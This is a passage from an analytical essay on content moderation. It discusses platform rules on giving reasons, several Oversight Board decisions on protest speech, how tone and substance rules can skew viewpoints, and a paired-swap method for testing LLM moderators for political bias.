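The duty to give reasons covers downranking as well as deletion, so a platform that secretly hides a critic's comments would normally break the law. With a proper statement of reasons, the writer of comment 2 would learn that the word "idiot" had counted against her and could point out that her comment also contained an argument. The platform could still decide that its ban on insults has no exceptions.

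The act helps less in the newspaper's own comment section. Its preamble gives such sections as an example of a minor feature that does not make a publisher an online platform, so the complaint rules probably don't apply there, though the duty to give reasons may. The act also does little about comment 4, because its procedure for reporting posts concerns illegal content, and it is legal to waste people's time as that comment does.

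### Political slogans that Facebook removed

Facebook users can also appeal to the Oversight Board, whose decisions on individual posts bind Meta. The Board applies the human rights standards that Meta has voluntarily agreed to respect, which require any restriction on speech to rest on a clear rule, have a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. These standards are closer to a constitutional test than anything else that governs American platforms.

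The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) concerned a July 2022 post with a cartoon in which the beard of Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader at the time, formed a fist around a chained woman. The caption called him "filthy" and used the slogan "marg bar", which literally means "death to" but which protesters often use to mean "down with". A moderator removed the post as a threat of violence, and Facebook restricted the writer's account. Meta's software closed the writer's appeal without anybody reading it. Meta restored the post as newsworthy after the Board took the case. By then, the government's day celebrating compulsory headscarves, an occasion critics use for protests, had passed.

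The Board found that the post had never broken the rule, because in Iran the slogan was political rhetoric and not a credible threat. It also found that no universal rule could work for such slogans. The same words about the novelist Salman Rushdie would be dangerous, since a religious ruling had called for his death and an attacker had recently tried to kill him. Meta accepted the Board's guidance on Iran, but in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader* it cited its "limited ability to know someone's intent". The Board's approach partly avoids that problem, because reviewers can learn what a slogan means at a protest without knowing what each writer intends.

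In the Oversight Board's *Colombia protests*, Facebook had removed a 22-second video from 2021 in which marchers insulted President Iván Duque over a tax reform, because their chant included one use of a Spanish slur for gay men. About 19,000 people had seen the post and fewer than five had reported it. The word broke Facebook's rule, and the Board agreed that it was a slur that could harm gay people. But the Board ordered Facebook to restore the post because the chant was mainly criticism of the president at an important moment in the country's politics. Facebook had an exception for newsworthy posts, but it could apply only if the first reviewers passed the case to a specialist team, which they had not done.

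In a third case, during protests in support of the imprisoned Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, a supporter called another Facebook user a "cowardly bot". Facebook removed the comment because "cowardly" was a negative claim about someone's character. The Oversight Board (2021) found that Facebook had applied its bullying rule correctly, but that the rule restricted speech more than necessary. The insult was also an accusation of bad faith, since bots don't hold the opinions they post. A strict tone rule can therefore punish people for complaining about trolls.

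### When judging substance becomes judging viewpoint

Sites could avoid punishing rude critics by asking whether a comment has substance, but someone then has to decide what counts as substance. Suppose the moderator believes that the city has already corrected its July count for the school holidays. Comment 2 then looks like an insult with a mistaken claim attached, and the moderator deletes it. If the moderator is wrong, the site has used a rule about manners to remove a valid objection because of the moderator's view of the traffic study.

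Relevance is not a neutral test either. NIH sometimes posted about an animal-free study by a researcher who used animals in other work. The D.C. Circuit noted that reasonable people could disagree about whether criticism of that other work was on topic. An LLM moderator would face the same question, and unless the site's policy settled it, the model would rely on assumptions from its training.

A tone rule can also affect one side more than another. Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents of the bus lane each write one comment, and 10 supporters and 30 opponents are rude. A filter that deletes all rude comments leaves 90 supporters and 70 opponents, so the opponents' share of the thread falls from 50% to about 44%, even though nobody designed the filter to favour the bus lane. Deletions also fell unevenly across political topics in Habibi and colleagues' simulation. Which side loses more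 comments depends on which is angrier. Perspective scored supporters of abortion rights higher in Ireland and the United States, while Lee and Kim found more hostile partisans on conservative YouTube channels.

Moderators can reduce the risk of judging viewpoints by setting a low bar for substance. A site could ask the model to quote any claim, reason or question in a comment, without rating how convincing it is. The model could quote "The schools are shut" from comment 2 but would find nothing to quote in comment 3. Trolls could easily pass this test by including a question, as comment 4 does, so the site would still have to look at conduct to catch polite bad faith. The test would also let through many bad arguments, which other commenters can answer.

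Researchers have done little to test LLM moderators for political bias. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* found extra false flags for Republican speakers, which shows that models react to party labels, but the study used harmless comments, not rude ones that make a political argument.

A site could run such a test by swapping the sides in real comments, so that "the bus people are crying again" becomes "the car people are crying again". Suppose it tries 200 pairs and the verdict changes in 32. If the model has no preference, about half of the changes should go each way. If the model flags only the attack on bus supporters in 24 pairs and only the attack on drivers in 8, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. The site would need to check the pairs by hand, because some insults apply to only one side. Equal results would not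 prove that the model is neutral, since it could still rate one side's arguments as more reasonable.
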